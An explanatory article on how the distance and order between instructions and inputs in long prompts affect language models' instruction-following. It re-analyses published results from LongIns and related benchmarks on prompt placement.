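# Distance between instructions and inputs in long prompts

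## What distance means in a prompt

A large language model is a computer program that writes by continuing the text it receives. People direct it with a prompt, and most prompts contain both instructions and inputs. An instruction says what to do with other text, or what form the answer must take. An input is the text the instruction applies to, such as a question, a document or a customer's message. In a short prompt the two sit next to each other. In a long prompt thousands of words can separate them, and models then often follow the instruction less reliably. In *LongIns*, a test of long prompts, Gavin, Zheng and colleagues (2024) attributed this to the distance between the two. That claim is hard to establish because widening the gap nearly always changes something else about the prompt.

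### Tokens, context and attention

Distance in a prompt is measured in tokens, the units in which models read and write text. A token is often a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token of English at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so 1,000 tokens is roughly 750 words.

The context is everything the model can use when it produces the next token. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that this includes the response itself, so the context grows with each token the model writes. The context window is the maximum size of the context, which is 1,050,000 tokens on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page and a million on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page. Most prompts fit easily within these limits, but Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows.

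A conversation normally begins with the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, usually from the application's developer. User messages and model replies then alternate. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, write such a conversation as a sequence (s, u₁, a₁, …, uₙ), where s is the system prompt, each u is a user message and each a is a model reply. In their notation, a rule stated anywhere in the sequence stays in force until the end. A turn is one message, though Anthropic and some researchers count a user's message and its reply as a single turn. Earlier turns normally stay in the context, so each new message is further from the system prompt. If each user message and its reply take 600 tokens together, the user's 21st message starts 12,000 tokens after the system prompt ends.

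Tokens affect one another through attention. In each layer, the model compares a token with itself and every earlier token, then converts the comparisons into weights. If s(i, j) is the score for token i compared with token j, the weight is exp(s(i, j)) divided by the sum of exp(s(i, k)) over all positions k up to i. The weights are positive and sum to one, and token i receives a weighted average of the information from those tokens. Because the total is fixed, any weight on added text leaves less for the instruction. This effect, called dilution, is one candidate explanation for lost compliance, and in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), extra attention to the instruction made small models follow it more often. The sum also stops at position i, so text that comes after a token cannot affect it.

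### One rule, 200 questions, three layouts

Suppose a teacher wants a model to check 200 answered physics questions against this rule: reject any answer that gives a number without its unit, even if the number is right, and at the end write the numbers of the rejected answers inside square brackets. The rule takes about 40 tokens. The LongIns prompts, which set the same kind of grading task, average 1.41 questions per 100 tokens, or about 71 tokens for each question with its answer. At that rate, the 200 questions and answers would take about 14,200 tokens, or some 10,650 words, which is less than 1.4% of GPT-6 Astra's context window.

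Two distances matter here. The instruction-to-input distance is the number of tokens between the instruction and the text it governs, in this case a particular question. The instruction-to-answer distance is the number of tokens between the instruction and the place where the model writes its answer. The teacher can put the rule before the questions, after them, or before every single one:

| Layout | Rule to question 1 | Rule to question 200 | Rule to start of answer | Total length |
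|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule first | 0 | 14,129 | 14,200 | 14,240 |
| Rule last | 14,129 | 0 | 0 | 14,240 |
| Rule before each question | 0 | 0 | 71 (nearest copy) | 22,200 |

A rule given once at the start for everything that follows is a global instruction, and a copy placed directly before each input is a local instruction. Tests of long documents often put the rule at the end. *LIFBENCH* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), for example, opens each prompt with a short description of the situation, continues with a text that runs to thousands of tokens, and ends with the instruction.

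The table shows that a simple comparison of layouts is hard to interpret because changing the layout changes several things at once. If the teacher moves the rule from the front to the back and the model's grading improves, the improvement could come from the instruction-to-answer distance, which drops from 14,200 tokens to zero, or from the order, since every question now comes before the rule instead of after it. The average instruction-to-input distance stays at about 7,065 tokens. Repeating the rule before each question cuts the instruction-to-input distance to zero, but it also puts a copy within 71 tokens of the answer, makes the prompt 56% longer and states the rule 200 times instead of once. Holding the total length at 14,240 tokens introduces another difference, because only 128 questions would then fit.

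The order of the rule and questions matters because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the rule comes first, the model can use it when processing a bare "9" as the answer to question 140, so its internal representation of that answer can reflect the missing unit. However, the rule is then 14,200 tokens before the point where the model starts its response. If the rule comes last, it is close to that point, but the model has processed all 200 answers without it. The model can still attend to its representations of those answers, but later text cannot change them.

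*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) measured how much the order of a prompt affects accuracy on multiple-choice reading tests, using 21 models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough gauge of its size). The models averaged 69.3% correct when the passage came before the question and options. When the passage came last, they averaged 54.5%, about what they scored with no passage at all. Older kinds of model that let every token draw on the whole text had almost no gap. When Ok and Lee kept the better order but blocked the options from drawing on the passage, accuracy fell by 26.8 points. So the loss comes from processing the options without the passage. Because they moved a passage rather than a rule, the result doesn't settle where a rule should go. The gap also shrinks when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, from 14.7 points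 to 7.5 in the small models and from 11.8 to 2.0 in Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger commercial model.

Reasoning also affects these distances. The instruction-to-answer distance in the table holds only for the first token of the answer. If the model writes 3,000 tokens of working before it lists the rejected answers, a rule at the end of the prompt is then 3,000 tokens away, and a rule at the front is 17,200 away. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) notes in a review of earlier tests that compliance tends to fall as answers get longer, but that alone doesn't show that distance is the cause. The working can also bring the rule closer to the answer by repeating it. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) observes that models which learned to reason through reinforcement learning (training by reward) often repeat parts of the user's request without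 being asked.

### Three ways to miss a rule

The teacher can't tell from a wrong list alone what went wrong. The model may have failed to recall the rule, in which case, when asked to state it, the model leaves out the part about units or invents a different rule. The simplest cause is that the rule is no longer in the context window. Some chat interfaces discard the oldest text when the window fills up, according to Anthropic, and this can remove an instruction given in an early message.

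A model can also state the rule correctly and still accept the bare "9". Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, tested for this failure. Seven models received research briefs with hard constraints, then revised their proposals over six exchanges while the user pressed for more novelty or one more component. In a copy of the conversation, Kruthof repeatedly asked each model to restate the constraints, and the restatements were 97.3% accurate. Yet with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of runs that broke or stretched a constraint despite a correct restatement ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B.

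Those percentages depend on the judge. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, every model's rate was higher, from 42.1% to 98.7%. Most of the cases that Claude flagged were constraints stretched a little rather than clearly broken. Human raters found an outright violation in 36.6% of the runs under pressure that they checked, against 7.7% when the model wrote its proposal in one go. The brief also stayed in the context throughout, so the restatements are only a weak test of memory. They show that the model could still find and reproduce the rule when it departed from it. Distance is unlikely to explain these departures, because conversations with the same number of turns in which the user only wrote "Continue" kept to the constraints better, by about a third of a point on a scale of 0 to 4.

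Ok and Lee's models could also recall text without using it well. When the options came before the passage, the models gave much worse answers than when the options came after it, yet they reproduced the options word for word slightly more often, 94.7% of the time.

A model can also apply the rule but give its output in the wrong form. It may find the right answers to reject but list them without the brackets, or list the accepted answers instead. With automatic checking, these failures are easy to confuse with cases where the model ignored the rule. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, added an unrelated task to prompts that carried a formatting rule, and checked the output of three models in two ways. The strict check tested the response as written, while the loose check passed it if any of eight tidied versions, such as one without stray spaces or headings, obeyed the rule.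 Compliance fell under both checks, and only slightly less under the loose one, so trivial slips of form explain little of the drop.

Mittal's results also vary considerably with the kind of rule. Adding a single arithmetic problem lowered compliance with rules about how to end the response by 50 points in DeepSeek-V3.1, while bans on certain words held up almost completely in all three models. Mittal's explanation is close to a distance effect, in that the model has written hundreds of tokens since the instruction by the time it reaches the end. However, there were only six prompts per kind of rule, and the comparison isn't quite fair, because ordinary prose will often avoid a forbidden word without the rule but won't end with a prescribed phrase by chance.

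For the teacher, a low score on the 200 questions could reflect any of these failures, and a score that changes with the layout could reflect distance, the order of the text, its length or the number of copies of the rule. Recent results on conversations also conflict. Xu and colleagues tested 14 models on conversations of 4 to 10 user messages and found that the models broke early rules no more often than recent ones; the difficulty came from having to satisfy several rules at once. In *SEQUOR* (2026), which runs to 50 turns, accuracy fell by up to 12% even when the user gave only one rule, in the first turn. Kutomanov points out that the model judging that test wrongly rejects 11.5% of correct answers. A constant error rate would not produce a decline, but the published data do not show whether the judge gets worse as the conversation gets longer.

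Ten messages may be too few for an effect to appear, or something other than distance may build up over the course of fifty. The open question is whether distance reduces compliance when everything else stays the same, by how much, and in which models.

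## One instruction at the start or one before every question

LongIns (Gavin et al., June 2024) compares a distant instruction with a nearby one more directly than most tests of long prompts. Models read long exams in which every question already had an answer, and had to list the numbers of the questions answered incorrectly. One version described the task once at the start, and another repeated the description before every question. At the longest length, all ten models with scores for both versions did better when the description was repeated, by a median of about 5 points out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 31.53 to 54.30, while its GPT-4-Turbo rose only from 40.91 to 44.91.

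Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are out of date. The design is still worth examining because the published tables support a better test of distance than the one Gavin and colleagues made with them.

### How the exams work

The questions come mostly from two existing collections of language tasks, Super-NaturalInstructions and BIG-bench. They cover seven types of task: question answering, classification, reading comprehension, translation, commonsense reasoning, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and picking out names in a text. Gavin and colleagues joined questions together into exams of seven lengths: 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. They made about 10% of the answers wrong and spread them evenly through each exam, with at least one in every short exam. There are 1,409 items at each length (apparently whole exams,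 though the paper calls them questions), and nearly a third of them are translation.

Their example of a 256-token exam has three physics problems, numbered from zero. Problem 0 asks how long a runner takes to cover 700 metres at 18 km/h, and the answer given is 160 seconds instead of the correct 140. The other two problems, about the speed of a train and the length of a platform, have correct answers, so the model should reply with the number 0 in brackets.

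The benchmark has three settings:

- GIST (Global Instruction & Single Task) has questions of one type, with the task description once at the start.
- LIST (Local Instruction & Single Task) also has questions of one type, but the description comes before each question.
- LIMT (Local Instruction & Multiple Tasks) mixes types of question and puts the matching description before each one.

GIST and LIST prompts end with the same paragraph, an instruction to give the numbers of the wrong answers in a specified format. The model therefore always reads this instruction just before it answers. The main difference between the prompts is where the task description appears. The only other difference, a small one, is that GIST prompts also include a request for the wrong answers near the start, right after the description.

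The task description doesn't always matter much. In the physics example, it is an instruction to answer a multiple-choice question with a letter from a to e. That is meant for someone solving the problems, and a model could mark them without it because each problem comes with its options. But in a classification task, the description may be the only place that defines the categories. If distance from the description is what lowers scores, it should lower them most in tasks like that. Gavin and colleagues report average scores for each type of task, but not how much each type gained from repetition, so we can't check this from the published results.

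A model can also infer the task from the exam itself, because nine in ten of the answers are correct and serve as examples. Gavin and colleagues think this explains why models did well at reading comprehension and picking out names, where the questions are all similar, and badly at commonsense reasoning, where they vary. These examples should also reduce the effect of placing the task description far from a question.

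### What the scores measure

LongIns scores each list of numbers with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of the listed answers that really are wrong, and recall (R) is the share of the wrong answers that the model listed. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose an exam has 30 questions and the answers to questions 4, 17 and 26 are wrong. A model lists 4, 9, 17 and 21 as wrong. Two of its four numbers are right, so precision is 1/2. It found two of the three wrong answers, so recall is 2/3. F1 is then 0.571, or 57.1 on LongIns's 0 to 100 scale. Simple accuracy would be a poor measure here because a model that lists nothing would score 90%, even though its F1 would be zero.

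F1 depends on how common the wrong answers are, which makes scores at different lengths hard to compare. A 256-token exam has about four questions on average and at least one wrong answer. A model that lists every question would score 40 if one answer in four is wrong, but only 18 if one in ten is. At 16,384 tokens in the GIST setting, only GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo scored above 18, so the other 15 models with a score did worse than they would have by listing every question.

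Scores would therefore fall somewhat on longer exams even if a model judged each answer just as well. Gavin and colleagues also showed eight models single questions, half with right answers and half with wrong ones, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged 87% correctly. At that rate on every question, it would average about 76 on a four-question exam with one wrong answer, and about 57 on a 230-question exam with 23. Its actual GIST scores were 54.61 at 256 tokens and 12.23 at 16,384. So the model really did get worse on long exams, but F1 exaggerates by how much. (This assumes that it is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers.)

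The same calculation shows that models lose points even when distance can have little effect. GPT-4-Turbo judged 95.7% of single questions correctly, which should give it about 92 on a four-question exam. It scored 69.59 with the description at the start and 71.62 with the description before each question.

The answer format is a likely reason. In *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once*, Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2024) had seven models label up to 100 short texts after a single shared instruction. Accuracy averaged 72.3%, against 75.5% when each text had its own prompt. They then asked for the numbers of all the texts with a given label, one label at a time, and accuracy was 32 points lower than when the models labelled every text. The drop appeared even with three or five texts. The models could pick out numbers well enough when labels replaced the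 texts, so the trouble came from judging and selecting at once. LongIns requires models to do both. The format is the same in GIST and LIST, so it doesn't favour either, but it makes a low score weak evidence of trouble with long prompts.

### How the gain changes with length

Gavin and colleagues base their claim about distance on the fact that models generally score higher in LIST than in GIST, but they don't calculate the differences. Subtracting their GIST scores from their LIST scores gives the gains below, for the ten models with both scores at the longest length:

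| Model | GIST, 256 tokens | LIST, 256 tokens | Gain | GIST, 16,384 tokens | LIST, 16,384 tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 45.71 | 67.71 | +22.00 | 3.10 | 37.25 | +34.15 |
| GPT-4o | 70.94 | 74.89 | +3.95 | 31.53 | 54.30 | +22.77 |
| GLM-4 | 69.20 | 60.25 | −8.95 | 12.01 | 34.15 | +22.14 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 33.48 | 25.93 | −7.55 | 5.22 | 10.69 | +5.47 |
| Qwen-Long | 61.58 | 64.85 | +3.27 | 10.33 | 15.44 | +5.11 |
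| Yi-Large-Turbo | 57.05 | 60.05 | +3.00 | 6.01 | 10.75 | +4.74 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 69.59 | 71.62 | +2.03 | 40.91 | 44.91 | +4.00 |
| LongChat-13B | 27.96 | 28.19 | +0.23 | 3.15 | 6.45 | +3.30 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 54.61 | 53.03 | −1.58 | 12.23 | 14.03 | +1.80 |
| Yi-Spark | 51.61 | 48.24 | −3.37 | 0.88 | 1.01 | +0.13 |

A gain at 16,384 tokens isn't good evidence of a distance effect by itself, because the extra copies, or having one near the answer, could help at any length. DeepSeek-Chat gained 22 points at 256 tokens, where no question can be more than about 250 tokens from the description. Distance probably didn't cause that gain, and whatever did may also account for much of the model's 34-point gain at 16,384 tokens.

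The increase in the gain from 256 to 16,384 tokens is better evidence. Any fixed benefit of repetition that is unrelated to distance is part of the gain at both lengths, so subtracting one gain from the other removes it. This leaves 12 points for DeepSeek-Chat, 19 for GPT-4o and 31 for GLM-4. All ten models gained more (or lost less) at the longer length, with a median difference of 3.4 points.

GLM-4 is the most convincing case. Repeating the description lowered its score by 7 to 11 points up to 2,048 tokens, but raised it by 8 points at 4,096 tokens, 14 at 8,192 and 22 at 16,384. A fixed benefit from repetition can't explain this change from a loss to a gain.

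The next table shows the same ten models at all seven lengths. Its last column counts every model with both scores, 15 up to 4,096 tokens and 13 at 8,192. These figures also come from subtracting the published scores.

| Exam length in tokens | Questions (approx.) | Median gain, ten models | Mean gain, ten models | Models that gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 4 | +1.1 | +1.3 | 8 / 7 |
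| 512 | 7 | +1.6 | +4.0 | 8 / 7 |
| 1,024 | 14 | −0.2 | +3.0 | 8 / 7 |
| 2,048 | 29 | +1.5 | +4.0 | 10 / 5 |
| 4,096 | 58 | +3.1 | +6.2 | 10 / 4 (one tie) |
| 8,192 | 116 | +3.9 | +8.5 | 12 / 1 |
| 16,384 | 231 | +4.9 | +10.4 | 10 / 0 |

Repeating the description helped about half the time at lengths up to about 1,000 tokens and nearly always beyond 4,000 tokens, which is what we would expect if distance matters.

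The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. DeepSeek-Chat, GPT-4o and GLM-4 account for three-quarters of the total gain at the longest length. The other seven models went from an average loss of 0.6 points to an average gain of 3.5. Gavin and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smallest gains may be noise. Some of the growth is also an artefact of scores near zero. Yi-Spark lost 3.37 points at 256 tokens and gained 0.13 at 16,384, but at that length it scored about 1 in both settings, so its score could hardly fall any further.

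GPT-4-Turbo hardly fits the pattern. Its gains vary between −3.1 and +4.3 points, with no clear trend. Yet Gavin and colleagues name this model when they say that performance degrades rapidly with distance across various models. GPT-4-Turbo did lose 29 points on longer exams in GIST, but it also lost 27 in LIST, where the description was right next to every question.

Results were similar for most of the other models. Between 256 and 16,384 tokens, the ten models lost an average of 41.6 points in GIST and 32.6 in LIST. Repeating the description therefore removed a little over a fifth of the decline. The rest must have other causes, such as the number of questions, the total length or the way F1 behaves.

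### What else differed between the two layouts

The gain grows with the exam, so a fixed difference between GIST and LIST can't explain it, but a difference that also grows with the exam could. One such difference is the number of copies of the description, which rises from about 4 to about 230. Another could be the number of questions or the length of the prompt, depending on how Gavin and colleagues measured length.

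LongIns reports almost the same density in both settings, 1.41 questions per 100 tokens in GIST and 1.39 in LIST. This is odd because LIST puts a description before every question, which should spread the questions out. Task descriptions in *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022) average 56.6 words, or about 75 tokens, slightly longer than the average LongIns question with its answer. If the repeated descriptions counted towards the length, the density in LIST should be closer to 0.7.

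The simplest explanation is that the stated length leaves out the repeated descriptions. A LIST prompt labelled 16,384 tokens would then contain about 33,000 if its descriptions were of average length. That would make the comparison unfair to LIST and its higher scores more impressive, because the models had to read twice as much text. But Gavin and colleagues give GPT-3.5-Turbo's context window as 16K, so it couldn't have read such a prompt in full. Even descriptions as short as the one in the physics example would have made the prompt too long. The researchers still report a score of 14.03 and don't explain whether they shortened the prompt.

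Alternatively, the stated length may include the repeated descriptions, while the density counts only the text of the questions. A 16,384-token LIST exam would then have room for only about 110 questions instead of 230, which would favour LIST. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested models on tasks that they do well one item at a time. Performance fell slightly with roughly 20 to 100 items and collapsed with more, and the number of items mattered more than the length of the context. If the same holds here, halving the number of questions would hardly matter in a short exam but could matter a lot in a long one. The gain from LIST would then grow with length even if distance had no effect.

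In LongIns, most models scored lower at the same exam length when the questions were shorter and therefore more numerous. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were the exceptions. The number of questions is a plausible cause of much of the decline in both settings, and changing only the length of the exam can't separate its effect from that of distance.

In a GIST exam, each question is further from the description than the one before it. Gavin and colleagues found that the GPT and Yi models were best at spotting wrong answers near the start of the exam and got gradually worse further in. Distance from the description would produce this decline, but so would a general weakness with later parts of a long text. In LIST, every question has its own copy of the description, so if distance matters, the decline should be flatter there. Comparing the two settings could have helped to separate these explanations,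 but Gavin and colleagues don't make that comparison.

Wang and colleagues found no clear decline of this kind in their labelling task. Errors were spread fairly evenly across the list of texts, even though the last texts were furthest from the shared instruction. This doesn't conflict with the LongIns result, because their prompts were much shorter than the longest LongIns exams. Their findings fit the coin-toss results on short exams.

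### The mixed exams

In the mixed setting, LIMT, a model can't infer the task from a long run of similar questions. Gavin and colleagues say that models generally did worse in LIMT than in LIST, but better than in GIST because each description is close to its question.

The published scores only partly support this. Six of the 18 models in the LIMT table (ChatGLM2-6B, DeepSeek-LLM-Chat, Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5-7B, InternLM2-7B and Llama3-8B) have exactly the same scores as in the GIST table, to two decimal places. Different exams would not produce identical scores at up to seven lengths, so this is almost certainly a copying mistake. The HTML version of the paper by Gavin and colleagues contains the same duplicated rows. The scores for these six models therefore can't be used as evidence about mixed exams. The number of exams in the set is also unclear, since the benchmark's description gives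 200 at each length and its table gives 50.

Nine of the other models have scores at 16,384 tokens. Eight did better in LIMT than in GIST, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse. But four of the nine also did better in LIMT than in LIST, so the mixed exams weren't clearly harder.

LIMT does help show whether the gain in LIST comes from repeating the same instruction hundreds of times. In LIMT, each question has a different description, so there is much less repetition. GPT-4o still scored 51.15 at the longest length, close to its 54.30 in LIST and far above its 31.53 in GIST. DeepSeek-Chat and GLM-4 show the same pattern. This suggests that a nearby description helps even when it isn't repeated many times. The evidence is limited because the mixed exams also contain different questions.

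The gains for DeepSeek-Chat and GLM-4 may come partly from a change of model between the GIST runs and the others. Both are commercial services, and a company can replace the model behind such a service without changing its name. Both had similar scores in LIST and LIMT at every length, while their GIST scores look out of place even on the shortest exams. At 256 tokens, DeepSeek-Chat scored 67.71 in LIST and 69.08 in LIMT, but 45.71 in GIST. GLM-4 scored 60.25 and 58.52, but 69.20 in GIST. Gavin and colleagues don't give dates or exact versions for their runs, and their test on single questions includes a "Deepseek-v1", a name that doesn't appear in the main results. This doesn't show that the models changed, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on two of the three largest gains.

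GPT-4o's scores are less suspicious, but its gain didn't grow smoothly with length either. It was 4 points at 256 tokens, 15 at 512, between 9 and 12 at the next three lengths, 15 at 8,192 and 23 at 16,384. The 11-point jump between 256 and 512 tokens is hard to explain by a couple of hundred extra tokens of distance.

### Claims without tests, and later work

Gavin and colleagues conclude from the comparison that the same problem affects how models rely on early messages in a conversation, and that repeating important instructions would make models much more expensive to run. Both conclusions are plausible, but LongIns doesn't test either, because each exam is a single prompt with no earlier turns and the paper reports no measurements of cost.

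LongIns doesn't seem to have been corrected, and nobody appears to have repeated its comparison between GIST and LIST on newer models. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) included both settings in *LOOM-Scope*, a toolkit for running long-prompt tests, but left LongIns out of the 12 benchmarks they ran on 14 newer models, such as Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The toolkit's documentation includes one rerun, of ChatGLM2-6B on exams of up to 8,192 tokens. Its average F1 was 11.54, against 11.99 in the results of Gavin and colleagues, and the two sets of scores differed by at most about a point at any length. This suggests that other people can reproduce the scoring. The rerun doesn't show the effect of repeating the description, because it gives one combined score for all tasks and ChatGLM2-6B isn't in the LIST table.

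Newer studies of other tasks have found broadly similar results. In *MGAL* (2026), a test in which models fill gaps in long documents, moving the instruction raised accuracy for the gaps near it and lowered accuracy for those further away. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) reports that models followed instructions about how to carry out a task 26% of the time when the instructions appeared only in a tool's description, and 65% of the time when they were repeated, which was the best of four placements. But the content of the instruction explained four times as much of the variation in compliance as its placement did.

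## Placing the instruction before or after the text

LongIns changed the number of copies of an instruction as well as its distance from the questions. A simpler experiment swaps the order of one instruction and one text. Researchers have run versions of it since 2023, and the results range from no effect to a 47-point drop in accuracy. The instruction usually works better after the text, but the largest differences come from texts only a sentence long, so distance can't fully explain them.

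### Early tests on translation and long documents

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction Position Matters in Sequence Generation with Large Language Models*, argued that models attend mostly to nearby words and so tend to forget an instruction that comes before a long input. They trained each of five open models twice, once on examples with the instruction before the input and once with it after. The models came from the BLOOMZ and LLaMA families and had 1.7 to 13 billion parameters. The main task was translation between English and either German or Chinese, scored with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a human translation.

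Putting the instruction last raised BLEU in 18 of the 20 comparisons (five models in four translation directions), but the median gain was only about half a point. The exception was a large gain for LLaMA-7B, from 23.83 to 30.50, when translating English into Chinese. On COMET, a second measure of translation quality, BLOOMZ-7.1B got slightly worse in all four directions. The largest gains, up to 9.7 BLEU points, came when Liu and colleagues tested language pairs missing from the translation training, such as French to German.

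Distance probably explains little of this, because the inputs were mostly a sentence or two long. A better explanation is that sometimes only the instruction specified which language to translate into. In the training examples, German and Chinese were always translated into English, while English could be translated into either German or Chinese. In the published scores, the median gain was 0.8 points for translation from English and 0.4 for translation into English. Both gains are small, but the difference is in the direction we would expect.

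Liu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. If x is the input, i the instruction and y the response, they use Bayes' theorem and some simplifying assumptions to write the instruction-last case as

P(y | x, i) ∝ P(y) · P(i | x, y)

In the instruction-last derivation, the last factor is the probability of the instruction given the input and the response, so the paper concludes that this order trains a model to attend to the instruction. For the instruction-first case it derives P(y) · P(x | i, y), which emphasises the input. But Bayes' theorem allows either expansion whichever text comes first, so the algebra gives no reason to prefer either order. The instruction-last derivation also assumes that the input and the response are independent when there is no instruction, which is clearly false of a sentence and its translation. The case for putting the instruction last therefore depends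 on the scores.

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *BAMBOO*, tried the same change on longer texts and without retraining the models. They put the instruction at the start, at the end or at both ends of documents in two sets, one with prompts of up to 4,000 tokens and one with prompts of 4,000 to 16,000. The four models were ChatGPT-16k (a version of GPT-3.5), Vicuna-7B, LongChat-7B and ChatGLM2-6B. This table averages their published scores over all four models and both lengths:

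| Task | Instruction at start | At end | At both ends | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering multiple-choice questions | 42.3 | 50.4 | 49.2 | 25 |
| Naming the last speaker in a dialogue | 19.6 | 10.3 | 13.8 | about 10 |
| Detecting false statements about a paper | 69.3 | 69.7 | 69.0 | 66.7 (same answer every time) |
| Putting scenes from a TV show in order | 50.1 | 48.3 | 51.3 | 50 |

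The last two tasks show little about placement because the models scored close to chance. In question answering, models scored higher with the instruction after the text than before it in 12 of 16 comparisons, although ChatGLM2-6B accounts for more than half of the total gain. Each score is based on only 100 questions, so a difference of a few points in one comparison means little. The average gain from placing the instruction after the text was 9.3 points for the longer documents and 7.1 for the shorter ones, so it grew only slightly with document length.

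Dong and colleagues treated the question as part of the instruction, so the two moved together. When both come at the end, a model reads the document before the question, and Ok and Lee found that models do much better in that order. The gain may therefore have come mostly from moving the question rather than the task description.

When the task was to name the speaker, by contrast, putting the instruction at the start worked better than putting it at the end in 13 of 16 comparisons. With the instruction at the end, the models did no better than guessing. The format of the dialogues probably explains this. Each line consists of some speech followed by "said by" and a name, and the final name is missing. If the instruction comes first, the prompt stops about where the name belongs and the model only has to continue the text, but an instruction at the end interrupts the text before the name.

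### Losing the task but not the question

In *From Prompts to Templates*, Mao, He and Chen (2025) kept the question in one place and moved only the task description. They had collected 2,163 prompt templates (reusable prompts with gaps for the user's text) from open-source applications. Developers usually opened these templates with the model's role or the task, and about 60% of the time they put the user's question in the last third.

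For the experiment, Mao and colleagues filled templates with reference texts and questions on topics such as medicine and programming. The question always came last, and the developer's instruction came either before or after the reference text. Human raters then scored the replies from 1 to 5, once for how well they answered the question and once for how well they followed the instruction:

| Model | What the raters scored | Instruction before text | Instruction after text |
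|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Following the instruction | 3.72 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3 70B | Answering the question | 4.52 | 4.84 |
| GPT-4o | Following the instruction | 4.26 | 4.60 |
| GPT-4o | Answering the question | 4.61 | 4.70 |

Placement affected how well the model followed the instruction about three to four times as much as it affected how well the model answered the question. In one example, the instruction asked for a curious fact and a relevant fact along with the answer, and the reference text was a long description of skin cancer. With the instruction first, the model answered the user's question well, but its curious fact was about skin in general and it left out the relevant fact. With the instruction after the text, it gave both facts, and both were about skin cancer. A developer who checked only the answers to users' questions would miss most of this problem.

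Mao and colleagues also report that instruction-first prompts got worse faster as the reference text got longer. A distance effect would produce this pattern, but only the instruction's distance from the answer differs between the two layouts. Its average distance from the reference text is the same in both.

The test in *MGAL* comes closer to isolating the distance between an instruction and its input. The model reads a United Nations report of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and chooses the missing sentences from a set of candidates. The instruction and candidates normally come after the whole report. Moving them to the middle or to just after the opening section helped with nearby gaps and hurt with distant ones.

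The models did better on the early gaps, and skipped fewer of them, when the block was near the start of the report than when it was at the end. A block near the start is further from the answer, so distance from the answer can't explain the gains for nearby gaps. Something about the block being close to the input helps.

However, the candidate sentences moved with the instruction, and a model has to compare each candidate with the text around a gap, so it may be the candidates that have to be close rather than the instruction. The task was also very hard for the 12 models in the benchmark, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They averaged only 21% with the block at the end.

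### Large effects on single sentences, small ones on maths

The largest differences come from very short texts. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on AG News, where the task is to assign a news item to a topic, and SST-2, where it is to decide whether a sentence is positive or negative. One of their prompts put the instruction and the list of labels before the text and asked for the answer after it. They compared it with the average of three other prompts, which they describe as keeping the instruction next to the input. Each score in the table is the percentage correct out of 500 examples:

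| Model | AG News, other prompts | AG News, instruction first | SST-2, other prompts | SST-2, instruction first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 27.6 | 84.2 | 62.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 81.8 | 47.4 | 92.1 | 86.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.7 | 33.8 | 92.3 | 48.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.9 | 41.6 | 88.4 | 43.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.2 | 66.0 | 89.7 | 83.2 |

Every model did worse with the instruction first, by 6 to 47 points, and sampling error can't account for any of the ten drops. But a long distance between the instruction and the answer can't have caused them either, because only about a sentence separated the two, compared with thousands of tokens in a long prompt.

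Placement may not have caused the whole loss. The prompts also differed in wording. One of the three comparison prompts included worked examples, and another had no explicit instruction. Part of the loss could also come from scoring. Mistral-7B got 43.4% on SST-2, where guessing would get about 50%, which suggests that some of its replies were in a form the scorer didn't accept. Karmakar and Chatterjee found this problem elsewhere in their study. When they asked models to reason before answering a school science test, measured accuracy fell to between 10% and 20%, but rescoring the same replies more flexibly recovered about 94% of the loss.

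On that science test (ARC-Challenge) and on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, putting the instruction first sometimes raised and sometimes lowered accuracy, by at most 6.3 points.

*Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) found similarly small effects in mathematics, and its comparison is cleaner because it moved one sentence without rewording it. The sentence instructed the model to think step by step and put the final answer in a box. The study placed it before or after each problem from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and averaged results over 64 attempts per problem.

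Moving the instruction from one side of the problem to the other changed the scores of 20 reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, by 0 to 3 points on the 2024 problems (median 0.7) and 0.1 to 2 points on the 2025 problems (median 0.4). Scores were generally slightly higher with the instruction after the problem, though not for every model. For comparison, the smallest DeepSeek model's 2024 score ranged from 18.3 to 36.7 when only the random seed changed, with 16 attempts per problem.

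### When the text doesn't reveal the task

These results suggest that placement matters most when the text alone doesn't show what the model should do with it, and least when the question makes the task clear. A model could classify, summarise, translate or continue a news item, and only the instruction specifies which. A competition problem already specifies a number to find, so a model can solve it without a separate instruction.

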